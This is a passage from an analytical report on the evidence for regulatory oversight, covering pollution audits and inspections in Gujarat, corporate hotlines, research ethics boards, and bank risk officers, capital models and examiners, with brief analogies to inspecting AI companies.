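About six months after the last audits, technicians measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. Their air pollution was also lower, and their share of readings within the legal limit was higher by less than three percentage points, but neither difference could be distinguished from chance.

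Pollution could fall without much improvement in compliance because many plants were far over the limit. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre. Plants that didn't send their wastewater on for further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. If a plant at that average cut its concentration by 0.21 standard deviations, it would still discharge about 148 milligrams per litre, nearly five times the limit.

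Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the harshest penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when it found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when the reading was above ten times the limit. More honest auditing raised the chance of detection for every violator, but a plant slightly over the limit was still unlikely to face a serious penalty.

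The emissions result is less secure than the result on false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued that the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. About 30 percent of plants in both groups also filed no audit report in a given year, and assigning an auditor does little if a plant can skip the audit without penalty. The worst polluters may have been especially likely not to file under the old rules.

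#### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of the reform. Its revised audit scheme of January 2015 provided for random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, a non-profit that promotes evidence-based policy, supported the original study.

India's national government followed with its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. They also assign registered auditors at random, according to *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), Vision IAS's summary for civil service candidates. Policy Circle's commentary, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, argues that the new system will need repeat audits by regulators and a pooled fee, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. The Gujarat experiment offers little assurance that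 random assignment will be enough without these measures.

### Doubling the number of inspections

While the audit experiment was running, the same researchers tested whether Gujarat simply needed more government inspections. They studied 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit study. The board roughly doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of the 960. The average plant had received about 1.2 visits in the year before the study. According to the supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the officials who decided on penalties didn't know which inspection reports came from the plants with extra visits, so they could not deliberately treat those plants differently.

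The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly and barely changed average pollution. According to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary of their work in Microeconomic Insights, the plants that responded were mainly those that would otherwise have been just over the limit. These plants had already installed the required equipment, and it worked when they ran it. The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the emissions limits, but it had no significant effect, which suggests that forgetting the rules was not the problem.

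Inspectors already knew where many of the worst polluters were. The extra visits uncovered more plants polluting at one or two times the limit, but did not uncover more at five or ten times the limit, which were the ones the board punished. An average plant had little reason to worry about another inspection because the board would probably not act on the results.

To estimate the value of inspectors' discretion, Duflo and colleagues modelled how the board picks plants to visit and how plants respond. In their simulations, inspections targeted by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model, because the experiment didn't randomise discretion. The model also assumes that the board chooses its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible, so the simulations don't cover a captured agency, which could use its discretion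 to avoid inspecting favoured companies.

Even the well-targeted inspectors knew little about what plants emitted, because they judged a year's pollution from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. This may help explain why honest auditors made a difference at the dirtiest plants when extra inspections did not, although the researchers didn't test this. *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance* (Baris, Gupta and Araral, 2025) likewise concludes that better inspections deter more than more inspections or larger fines do when the regulator is short of capacity and companies can game the checks.

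The American inspections worked better, probably in part because OSHA first selected dangerous workplaces and then randomised among them, so an extra visit usually went somewhere with many injuries to prevent. In Gujarat, the lottery covered the whole range of plants, including many that the board would never have punished. "Random inspection" can therefore mean quite different policies, and an agency can use its own judgement to choose which sites enter the lottery.

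### Calling the company hotline

A company's internal reporting channel is harder to study, because outsiders rarely see what happens to a complaint. American law effectively requires publicly traded companies to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously, and most do so through a telephone line, website or email address. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, got around part of the problem by sending four inquiries through these channels to each of nearly 250 companies. The inquiries described possible manipulation of financial statements, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and asked what to do about it.

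Twenty percent of the companies had an obstacle in at least one reporting channel, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. Many of these obstacles would have stopped a real report. But when an inquiry got through, more than 90 percent of companies replied promptly. This is evidence against the strongest version of Krawiec's argument, that the whole structure is for show, although a prompt reply takes little effort and commits the company to nothing.

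The companies that most needed a working hotline tended to have worse ones. About 13 percent of the sample explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, and companies with recent regulatory violations or characteristics that predict weak internal controls were more likely to do so. Companies with predicted weak controls were also more likely to answer the bribery inquiry by saying, without asking for more information, that the conduct could go ahead. Short and Toffel found a similar pattern in self-policing.

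Soltes measured whether a company answered, but not whether it corrected anything. In an article that Soltes quotes, an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, described how investigators discovered that more than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to the same theft scheme. Nobody had followed them up, and a loss that might have been $7,000 exceeded $100,000. The study also lacked a randomised treatment. Every company already had its own reporting arrangements, so the results can't show whether having a hotline reduces misconduct.

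The laboratory experiment in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) examined reporting systems where misconduct was punished mildly and hesitantly, as it usually is inside companies. As the title indicates, such systems may do harm. One danger is that they make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

Regulators could repeat Soltes's test at very little cost. Historically, they had not checked whether company hotlines worked, and auditors' usual work did not include verifying them. Soltes suggests that the FBI could call a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for having one.

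### The limits of the experiments

The evidence that an inspector's presence improves safety is the strongest, because two American studies with different samples both found about 9 percent fewer injuries. The evidence on auditors' incentives shows a much larger effect, but it comes from one package of reforms in one state. The case for letting inspectors choose their targets is based on a randomised experiment in which scattered visits did little, and on a simulation of targeted ones.

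None of these experiments randomly assigned companies to self-governance or state inspection. Uninspected workplaces in California could still have received a visit, and both groups of plants in Gujarat remained under the Pollution Control Board. If the prospect of an inspection already makes everyone more careful, comparing visited and unvisited workplaces misses that benefit. The 9 percent is the effect of an additional visit within an existing inspection system, and abolishing the system might do considerably more harm than forgoing one visit.

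The experiments also needed frequent, countable harms. A workplace in the OSHA program could expect about 27 serious injuries in five years, and Gujarat had numerical limits for each pollutant. Suppose 20 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic accident every year, and inspections of ten chosen by lottery cut their risk in half. Over five years, the expected number of accidents is 0.25 in the inspected group and 0.5 in the uninspected group. There is a 47 percent chance that neither group has any, so even a very effective inspectorate could appear to have no effect. Researchers studying rare disasters have to measure something that comes earlier, such as whether a checker notices a known fault.

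Back-checks are also harder to interpret when experts disagree on how to measure a danger. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their readings pointed to false reporting. Without an agreed method, two honest checkers can reach different answers, and a regulator that ties their pay to agreement may only teach them to copy each other.

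Capture and drift may also take longer to develop than these studies lasted. The OSHA researchers tracked injuries for five years after an inspection to see how long the benefit lasted, but they did not measure whether inspectors became more lenient. The audit experiment ran for two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that its results might weaken later if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

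## Tests of research ethics committees

Most researchers who have tested ethics committees gave the same proposal to several of them and compared the decisions. In one undercover test, government investigators sent three commercial boards a proposal for a medical device that didn't exist.

### One proposal, two committees

Congress and the Public Health Service made ethics committees for animal research compulsory at federally funded American laboratories in 1985, according to *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*. Like most boards that review research on people, these committees belong to the institution whose work they approve and monitor.

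In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (2001), Plous and Herzog had a second committee review each of 150 proposals that committees at American universities and colleges had recently reviewed. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee turned a proposal down, the other usually approved it.

Unrelated decisions can still agree quite often. Suppose two committees each approve 80 of the same 100 proposals, and each picks its 20 rejections out of a hat. On average, the decisions will look like this:

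| | Second committee approves | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee approves | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| First committee rejects | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The committees agree on 68 proposals, but only because both approve most of what they see. The second committee approves 80 percent of proposals overall. It approves the same share of those the first committee rejects (16 of 20), so a researcher rejected by one committee has the same chance at the other as anyone else.

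Statisticians correct for chance agreement with a measure called kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In the table, kappa is zero. If the committees had agreed on 84 proposals, kappa would be (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5, and if they had agreed on all 100, it would be 1.

A study can find a kappa near zero even when the committees reject most bad proposals. Suppose 10 proposals in every 100 are bad, and each of two committees independently rejects 60 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones. The two would agree on 79 proposals, compared with 74.5 by chance, so kappa would be only about 0.18. A study of 150 proposals could easily fail to detect such weak agreement. Plous and Herzog's result is strong evidence against a shared standard that committees apply reliably, but weaker evidence that review is useless.

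Their other finding is harder to dismiss. Reviewers judged 61 percent of the proposals to be hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. Some committees may not have considered it their job to assess the design. *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, a review of empirical studies, notes that the United States doesn't require animal ethics review to assess scientific validity, and that members were less likely to discuss it. Members also disagree widely about their role and how much authority the committee has. Committees that disagree about their job will disagree about proposals even when they read them carefully.

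### One study, many hospitals

Large medical studies used to provide a natural version of the same test, because each participating hospital sent the plan to its own board. Henry Silverman and colleagues (2001) compared 16 boards that had reviewed the same trial in patients with severe lung injury. One board waived informed consent, five allowed relatives to consent by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to take part. Only three of the 16 approved consent forms contained every basic element that federal rules require. This last figure measures error as well as disagreement, because anyone can check a form against the list in the rules.

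Lee Green and colleagues (2006) followed an observational study, designed to qualify for expedited review, through the review boards of 43 sites in the Veterans Affairs health system. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, one wrongly exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12 percent asked for any change to the substance or procedures of the study. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent form. The reviews took about 4,680 hours of staff time, or 109 per site.

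Lura Abbott and Christine Grady systematically reviewed the empirical research on American research ethics boards in 2011. They found plenty of evidence that boards varied in how they interpreted the regulations, how long they took and what they decided. They found no published study that evaluated whether boards protected research participants, although boards had been compulsory for federally funded research for more than 35 years.

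In a 2023 report that cited Abbott and Grady, GAO asked the health department to bring experts together on how to measure the committees' effectiveness. The department held several meetings in 2023 and 2024. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although the department had not adopted any new way of measuring effectiveness.

### The fictitious device

When two committees disagree, their disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Investigators can find out by submitting a study with deliberate faults. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress about an undercover investigation that Kutz's unit at GAO began in January 2008. The investigators invented a device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a surgical product for women that matched the FDA's examples of devices posing significant risk. They sent the study plan to three independent boards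 and communicated only by email and fax.

One board unanimously approved the study after the company falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board accepted this claim as a reason to skip further risk assessment, although a search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. It also never asked to see the animal tests mentioned in the plan. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe," and the main change it requested was a consent form simple enough for a fifth-grade reader.

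The other two boards asked for so much detail, including the animal results and a diagram of the incisions, that the investigators gave up. A member of one of these boards called the plan the riskiest thing the board had ever seen. But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career.

The test showed that a lenient board could work for major companies without anyone noticing its leniency. The board that approved the device had reviewed drug trials for large pharmaceutical firms, and more than 70 research institutions had named it in their assurances to the government. But three boards are too few to estimate how many would approve such a study, and the investigators deliberately chose boards with light initial paperwork. They tested no university board, so the result can't show that commercial boards are worse than university ones.

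An applicant who can choose among boards needs only one lenient board. If a third of boards would approve a bad plan, an applicant who tries three at random has a 70 percent chance of at least one approval. A university researcher usually has to accept the university's own committee, so internal review is better in this respect than a market in which the customer picks the reviewer.

The investigators also tested the government's checks. They set up a fake review board whose office was a mailbox, advertised "Fast Approval!", and registered it with the health department through an online form. The department then approved an assurance in which the fake device company named the fake board as its reviewer. A real company sent the fake board a plan for human trials involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. Three federal employees were handling about 600 registrations and assurance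 applications a month, or roughly ten per person per working day, and they didn't check whether the information was true. Officials told the investigators that more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

The board and its regulators acted quickly once the test was public. *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, by ProPublica, identified the lenient board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company, which admitted to vulnerabilities and promised reforms. The FDA sent Coast a warning letter within three weeks of the hearing. According to GAO's later report, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and eventually closed. After the fake registration, OHRP added a notice to its website that registration doesn't mean the office has evaluated a board's competence.

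### Commercial boards and federal inspectors

Independent boards made up only 2 percent of American boards in 2021 but reviewed nearly half of investigational drug research. Pandemic restrictions at universities may have inflated their share of reviews, though it had been rising for a decade. Private equity investors have helped to merge the boards into larger companies. In April 2021, 31 organisations had registered independent boards, but GAO estimated that only 19 were still operating them at the time of its review.

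The main attraction of independent boards is speed. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards inside research institutions took about 18 weeks. Independent boards meet more often and can pay their members. University boards depend on unpaid staff with other work to do, and some try to improve a study's design as well as check whether it could harm people. Faster review may therefore reflect better organisation, a narrower view of the job or less care, and turnaround times alone aren't enough to tell which.

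From fiscal 2010 to 2021, the FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 7 percent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent of all its board inspections. These results are weak evidence of how well a board judges risk, because the most common problems in the FDA's warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

The two federal offices also inspect in very different depth. An FDA inspection covers up to three studies, while OHRP sends eight to ten people to review 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet. About half of OHRP's routine inspections found that a board had broken the rules. That figure isn't directly comparable with the FDA's 4 percent, because the FDA's figure covers only the most serious category and OHRP completed just 29 routine inspections in twelve years. Still, the contrast fits the evidence from Gujarat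 that a better inspection of a site can be more useful than another brief one.

Few findings led to penalties. Over the same twelve years, the FDA ordered eight boards to stop or restrict some of their work, and OHRP imposed no restrictions. The offices also chose whom to inspect partly using unreliable data. One organisation with eight boards had reported its total number of studies for each board, so it appeared to handle eight times its real workload. OHRP didn't verify these numbers.

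More recently, the two offices have moved in different directions. The FDA finished assessing 86 board inspections in fiscal 2024, up from 29 in 2021, according to FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*. It found that only two of the 86 warranted official action. In the same year it assessed 609 inspections of the researchers who run trials, about seven times as many. The FDA therefore inspects a fair amount of research directly, but most of those inspections are not of the boards.

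WCG, one of the large commercial review companies, explains in *The FDA's Updated IRB Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Inspection Manual* that the manual, revised in April 2025, allows FDA inspectors to ask for a remote assessment instead of visiting a board. The FDA says a remote assessment is not equivalent to an on-site inspection, but the agency needs some way to reach more boards. It calculated that visiting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times as many as it does now. GAO reports that the FDA is also exploring AI tools to increase the number of inspections.

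The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) has shrunk, and its open compliance cases fell from ten in the first quarter of fiscal 2025 to three a year later, none of them routine, according to its *DCO Activity Data*. Over the same period, quarterly complaints about research under its rules rose from 25 to 47. Open cases can also fall because an office is finishing its work, and OHRP handles some allegations without opening a case. But the office told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its efforts to improve how it selects boards for inspection. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost the job in July 2025, after six months, during government-wide dismissals. When an inspecting office shrinks, a regime that combines internal committees with state inspection can become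 almost pure self-governance without any change to the written rules.

### Laxity and paperwork

Some critics say the boards have become too quick and too lenient, while others say they have moved in the opposite direction. The evidence that boards are lenient is fairly good, but the evidence that they have become more lenient is poor, because nobody has given them the same test case several years apart. Kutz noted that a 1996 GAO report had already found some boards spending one or two minutes on a review, and that the health department's inspector general complained in 1998 of too many reviews done too fast.

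The other group says that the boards have expanded far beyond their purpose. Kevin Haggerty, a Canadian sociologist who had served on his university's ethics board, named this "ethics creep" in a 2004 article. He described boards taking on activities that nobody used to consider their concern, and regulating what they already oversaw in ever finer detail. *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), by the historian Zachary Schrag, traces part of the process, showing how officials extended rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and surveys with little evidence that such research was hurting people. The law professor Carl Schneider goes furthest in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that the system does more harm than good because serious injuries to research subjects are rare while delays to useful medical research cost lives.

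Green's 43 sites provide the best data supporting the complaint about paperwork, since most boards demanded revisions but few of the revisions affected the study itself. Schneider's larger claim is harder to assess because it requires comparing lives lost to delay with harms the boards prevented, and there is no good estimate of those harms.

Inspectors can push boards towards paperwork too. When the FDA cites boards for thin minutes, incomplete member lists and missing quorums, a sensible board administrator will spend more time on minutes, lists and quorums. In 2007 OHRP objected that a project in Michigan, in which intensive care units used a checklist to prevent catheter infections, had not gone through full ethics review. Infections had fallen by up to two thirds. The office relented early the next year, after a public outcry. In that case the state pressed for more review than the internal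 committee had required.

A board can also be lax and preoccupied with paperwork in the same meeting. The board that approved the fictitious device insisted on a simpler consent form but never checked whether the device was legal to sell. Boards can easily correct wording on the page, but checking a claim takes outside effort and may lose them a client. A board under pressure to be both fast and well documented will tend to correct a lot of wording and check few claims. When the federal government revised its rules, it openly reversed some of the expansion by exempting more kinds of low-risk research from review.

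### In defence of the committees

Two reasonable ethics committees can weigh the same small risk against the same benefit and reach different decisions, and no instrument can settle the disagreement the way a pollution meter could in Gujarat. Even federal inspectors have struggled to say what the right answer is. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 American sites gave premature babies different levels of oxygen. In 2013, OHRP found that the consent forms approved at the lead site had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death in one group. It then put enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means, and it was still finalising that guidance in January 2023, so it is hard to blame a committee for misjudging the standard.

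This defence covers judgements about risk and benefit, but not the consent forms that omitted required elements or the board that failed to look up a device in a public database.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a committee is failing, either. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* reports that Swedish animal ethics committees approved the great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000, 18.1 percent of them only after changes. Most of the requested changes aimed to reduce the animals' suffering. Some critics took the approval rate as a sign of failure, while others replied that there is no standard for how many proposals a committee should reject. Researchers who expect a review may drop their worst ideas or fix them first. The undercover investigators, for example, withdrew from the two boards whose questions they couldn't answer. A committee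 that deterred every bad proposal would approve everything it received, but so would one that deterred nobody and read none of the proposals.

Local boards may also know things that a distant one doesn't, such as a state's laws, the patients a hospital serves or a researcher's reputation. Such local differences could explain some of the variation between hospitals, but they seem unlikely to explain most of the rewording that Green's sites asked for. Researchers have done little to test the value of local knowledge separately.

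Federal policy is nevertheless moving away from local review. Most federally funded studies that span several American sites must already use a single board. In June 2026 the health department announced measures to speed up clinical trials, partly in response to competition from China. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026) reports that the FDA plans to go ahead with a rule, first proposed in 2022, that would extend the single-board requirement to the research it regulates. The department also plans roundtables on reforming the boards.

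Using a single board avoids duplicated work and contradictory demands but also eliminates second opinions. Suppose each of ten local boards has a 30 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they work independently, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will notice, although its refusal protects only its own patients unless the other sites hear about it. A single board of the same quality has a 70 percent chance of missing the flaw, which would affect every site. Its mistakes will also be harder to discover because there will be no other decision on the same study for comparison.

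## Statistical studies of banks, their compliance officers and their examiners

Nobody has a good count of the injuries that research ethics committees prevent, but bank performance is better documented. Banks regularly report their bad loans, many have a share price that changes daily, and bank failures have known dates. Economists can therefore check whether banks with stronger internal controls or stricter inspectors later lost less money.

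### Risk officers

Many large banks have a risk committee of board members and a chief risk officer, who tracks how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored the strength and independence of risk management at 74 of the largest American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's, and if the risk committee was experienced and active.

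The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* reports that the companies that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis fared better during it, with fewer bad loans, better operating results and share returns, and lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

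Because the scores predate the crisis, the pattern can't simply reflect banks that strengthened their controls after heavy losses. But a cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and in that case forcing a reckless bank to appoint a risk officer might change little. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules under it required large holding companies to have risk committees and the largest to have chief risk officers. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* (2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, raises the possibility that banks comply but treat the requirements as merely a nuisance, which is close to Krawiec's complaint about window dressing.

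*Risk governance* reports more encouraging results from American holding companies that adopted stricter standards after regulators intervened. Companies whose boards formally decided how much risk to accept performed significantly better and had less tail risk. But some companies will have responded to the regulators more willingly than others, so willingness may again explain part of the difference.

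Whom the risk officer reports to may matter as well as the pay. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. The same doubt about cautious boards applies here.

### When banks grade their own risk

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. Banks find capital expensive, and the amount they need depends on how risky their loans are. The state used to fix a risk weight for each broad type of loan. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could instead calculate the risk with its own model once the supervisor had approved it. If a bank needs capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted loans,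 it needs €8 million for €100 million of loans with a risk weight of 100 percent. If its model gives those loans a weight of 60 percent, it needs only €4.8 million.

This arrangement resembles Braithwaite's company-written, state-approved rules. German banks adopted it one loan portfolio at a time, so for some years a single bank held some loans under its own model and others under the fixed weights. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to study the models' effects. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain underreported more.

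In an earlier version of their paper, Behn and colleagues calculated that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If 2 percent of borrowers defaulted, for example, the models would have predicted 1 to 1.5 percent. The banks also charged higher interest on loans they made under the model-based approach, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they were telling the supervisor, and that the gap was not just an innocent modelling error.

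Checking banks' risk estimates against actual defaults takes years. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, tested them more quickly by comparing different banks' estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. The borrower's chance of default is the same whichever bank estimates it, so honest estimates should not depend on the bank's capital. But banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. The pattern held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so permanent optimism at some banks can't explain it.

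In their working paper, Plosser and Santos put the difference in estimated default probability at up to one percentage point, which could raise the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33 percent. A bank with a true ratio of 9 percent would then appear to have 12 percent. The low-capital banks' estimates also tracked the loans' interest rates less closely, so they seem to have been less informative as well as too low.

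Banks can disagree about a borrower for innocent reasons. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve data on syndicated loans and found that disagreement also reflects differences in banks' credit models and private information. But innocent disagreement should raise estimates about as often as it lowers them, and there is no obvious reason for it to vary with a bank's need for capital.

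In both settings, researchers detected the bias by comparing the banks' reports with later defaults or another bank's estimate. A supervisor who reviewed one model at a time could easily have missed it. A frontier developer has a similar incentive if its own test results determine whether it must pay for stronger safeguards.

### Compliance officers and the Haider case

Compliance officers are harder to study than risk officers. Companies seldom publish their compliance officer's pay or reporting line, and suspicious activity reports are secret, so outsiders can't count the reports that an officer should have filed but didn't. The evidence on what makes these officers effective is therefore mostly indirect. The most prominent American case on their personal liability shows why simple measures of independence may miss the problem.

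Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram from 2003 to 2008. MoneyGram is a money transfer company, not a bank, but the Bank Secrecy Act also requires it to have a compliance program. Swindlers were persuading people to wire them money, for example to collect a nonexistent lottery prize, and some MoneyGram outlets took part in the fraud. According to the Justice Department, the company's fraud department recommended closing particular outlets, but sales executives rarely approved. In 2012 MoneyGram agreed to forfeit $100 million.

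In December 2014 FinCEN assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider personally and sued to collect it. Haider argued that the law allowed such a penalty only against the company, but a federal judge in Minnesota rejected the argument in January 2016. Haider settled in May 2017, paying $250,000 and accepting a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. Haider also accepted responsibility for failing to close outlets despite strong signs that they were complicit, and for a program in which the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't receive the fraud department's data.

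In Tirole's model, personal liability discourages officers from suppressing findings, but perhaps not by much. If an officer expects a 10 percent chance that the state will discover a suppressed finding, a $250,000 payment is an expected loss of $25,000, which a good bonus could easily outweigh. A ban from the profession probably deters more, at least for someone far from retirement.

Liability can also punish people for decisions they didn't control. If sales executives can keep an outlet open over the fraud department's objections, fining the compliance officer doesn't give that officer any more authority over sales. The risk of a personal fine might help the officer win an argument with sales, or it might lead capable people to take other jobs. The Haider case can't show which effect is larger.

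Officers can also protect themselves by reporting too much. In Előd Takáts's (2011) model, large fines for missed money laundering lead banks to report barely suspicious transactions, which makes the useful reports harder to find. Takáts found American data consistent with the model. The fines fell on banks, but an officer who faces a personal fine has the same reason to report when in doubt.

### Strict and lenient examiners

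The simplest way to compare inspectors is to have two of them examine the same bank, as American law has done for years. A state agency and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, take turns examining most state-chartered banks, with one examination every 12 or 18 months. Examiners rate the bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

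Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to measure how much a bank's rating depends on who examines it. The bank can't choose whose turn it is, and its true condition is unlikely to rise and fall with the rotation schedule, so if its ratings do, the examiners are the likely cause. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered state banks with under $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better, between 1996 and 2010.

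Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits when a federal agency was in charge, presumably because its examiners made them recognise losses they had delayed reporting.

Bank failures were more common in states with more lenient supervisors. In a 2013 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues also found that a state's leniency towards a particular bank predicted later severe distress at that bank. Federal examiners were evidently noticing at least some real problems that state examiners let pass, rather than simply being too harsh.

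The two versions explain the gap differently. In 2012, the researchers thought that capture by local industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences. By 2013, they attributed the gap to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money, and found no support for corruption as an explanation. Even without favouritism, a weak bank can escape correction because a state official knows that local businesses need its loans. A government that hopes to attract AI companies could put its inspectors in a similar position.

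### Fewer examiners, and more

Both kinds of examiner in the rotation study still carried out inspections. An office move in the 1980s left one region with few examiners. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly took deposits and made mortgages, in five southern and southwestern states. In 1983 its supervisors were ordered to move to Dallas, and most refused. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision department left and that the two remaining field agents had to monitor almost 500 thrifts.

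Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment. The thrifts' finances hadn't caused it, so their later behavior is more likely to have resulted from losing their examiners. To separate this effect from that of the regional economy, with its oil boom and bust, the researchers also looked at similar institutions that had a different supervisor. They also compared the thrifts with thrifts elsewhere that were under identical rules.

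The thrifts without examiners made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures were more expensive, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions. The understaffing lasted until 1986. That year, according to Kandrac and Schlusche, the national regulator brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in a 2017 version of their study that the thrifts' additional risk-taking stopped after the reinforcements arrived.

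The comparison with institutions under other supervisors makes this study some of the best evidence that inspection restrains risk. The written rules stayed the same, but the thrifts behaved differently when there was almost nobody to enforce them. But the study covers an extreme loss of staff during a turbulent decade for thrifts, so it can't show how much harm a cut of 10 or 20 percent would do.

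A study of banks that receive extra supervisory attention points to the same conclusion. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, and supervisors in each concentrate on the largest banks in their district. A bank that ranks among the largest in a small district may therefore receive more attention than a bank of the same size and business in New York. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) confirms this using supervisors' time records, then matches top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. In an early version of the work, described on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2016), the top five banks in a district received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than similarly sized banks outside the top five.

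The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. As with the randomised safety inspections in California, closer oversight seems to have reduced harm without a measurable cost to the business. The matching can't remove every difference between banks, though. A bank that dominates its region may have safer customers or more conservative management for reasons unrelated to supervision.

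The extra inspections in Gujarat achieved much less, probably in part because they were brief spot checks. American bank supervisors can spend their extra hours following up on a known concern at a bank whose internal papers they already read.

### Examiners who go to work for banks

Many examiners could earn more at the banks they examine. This could make them lenient toward a possible future employer, which economists call the quid pro quo explanation. It could also make them strict, because toughness shows expertise and complicated enforcement makes people who understand it more valuable to banks. Economists call this the "regulatory schooling" explanation.

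The direct evidence from banking mostly goes against the quid pro quo. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the revolving door as an explanation for state regulators' leniency. Three of the same economists, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), used published CVs to trace the careers of a large sample of bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks mainly rewarded leniency. Shive and Forster (2017) found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell after it hired a former regulator, which suggests that such firms hired former regulators for their expertise at least as much as for favours.

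Some of the best opposing evidence comes from outside banking. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers, and the researchers linked it to lower-quality patents.

Favours are easier to detect in the patent study because a patent examiner usually makes an individual decision about an identifiable firm. Bank examiners work in teams and keep most of their findings confidential, so the averages that Lucca and colleagues studied could hide a favour to one bank. Their result makes it unlikely that banks systematically reward leniency with jobs, but it doesn't rule out favours at particular banks. The patent study may be the more relevant warning for a small AI inspectorate overseeing a handful of companies, because each inspector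 would know who the likely employers are.

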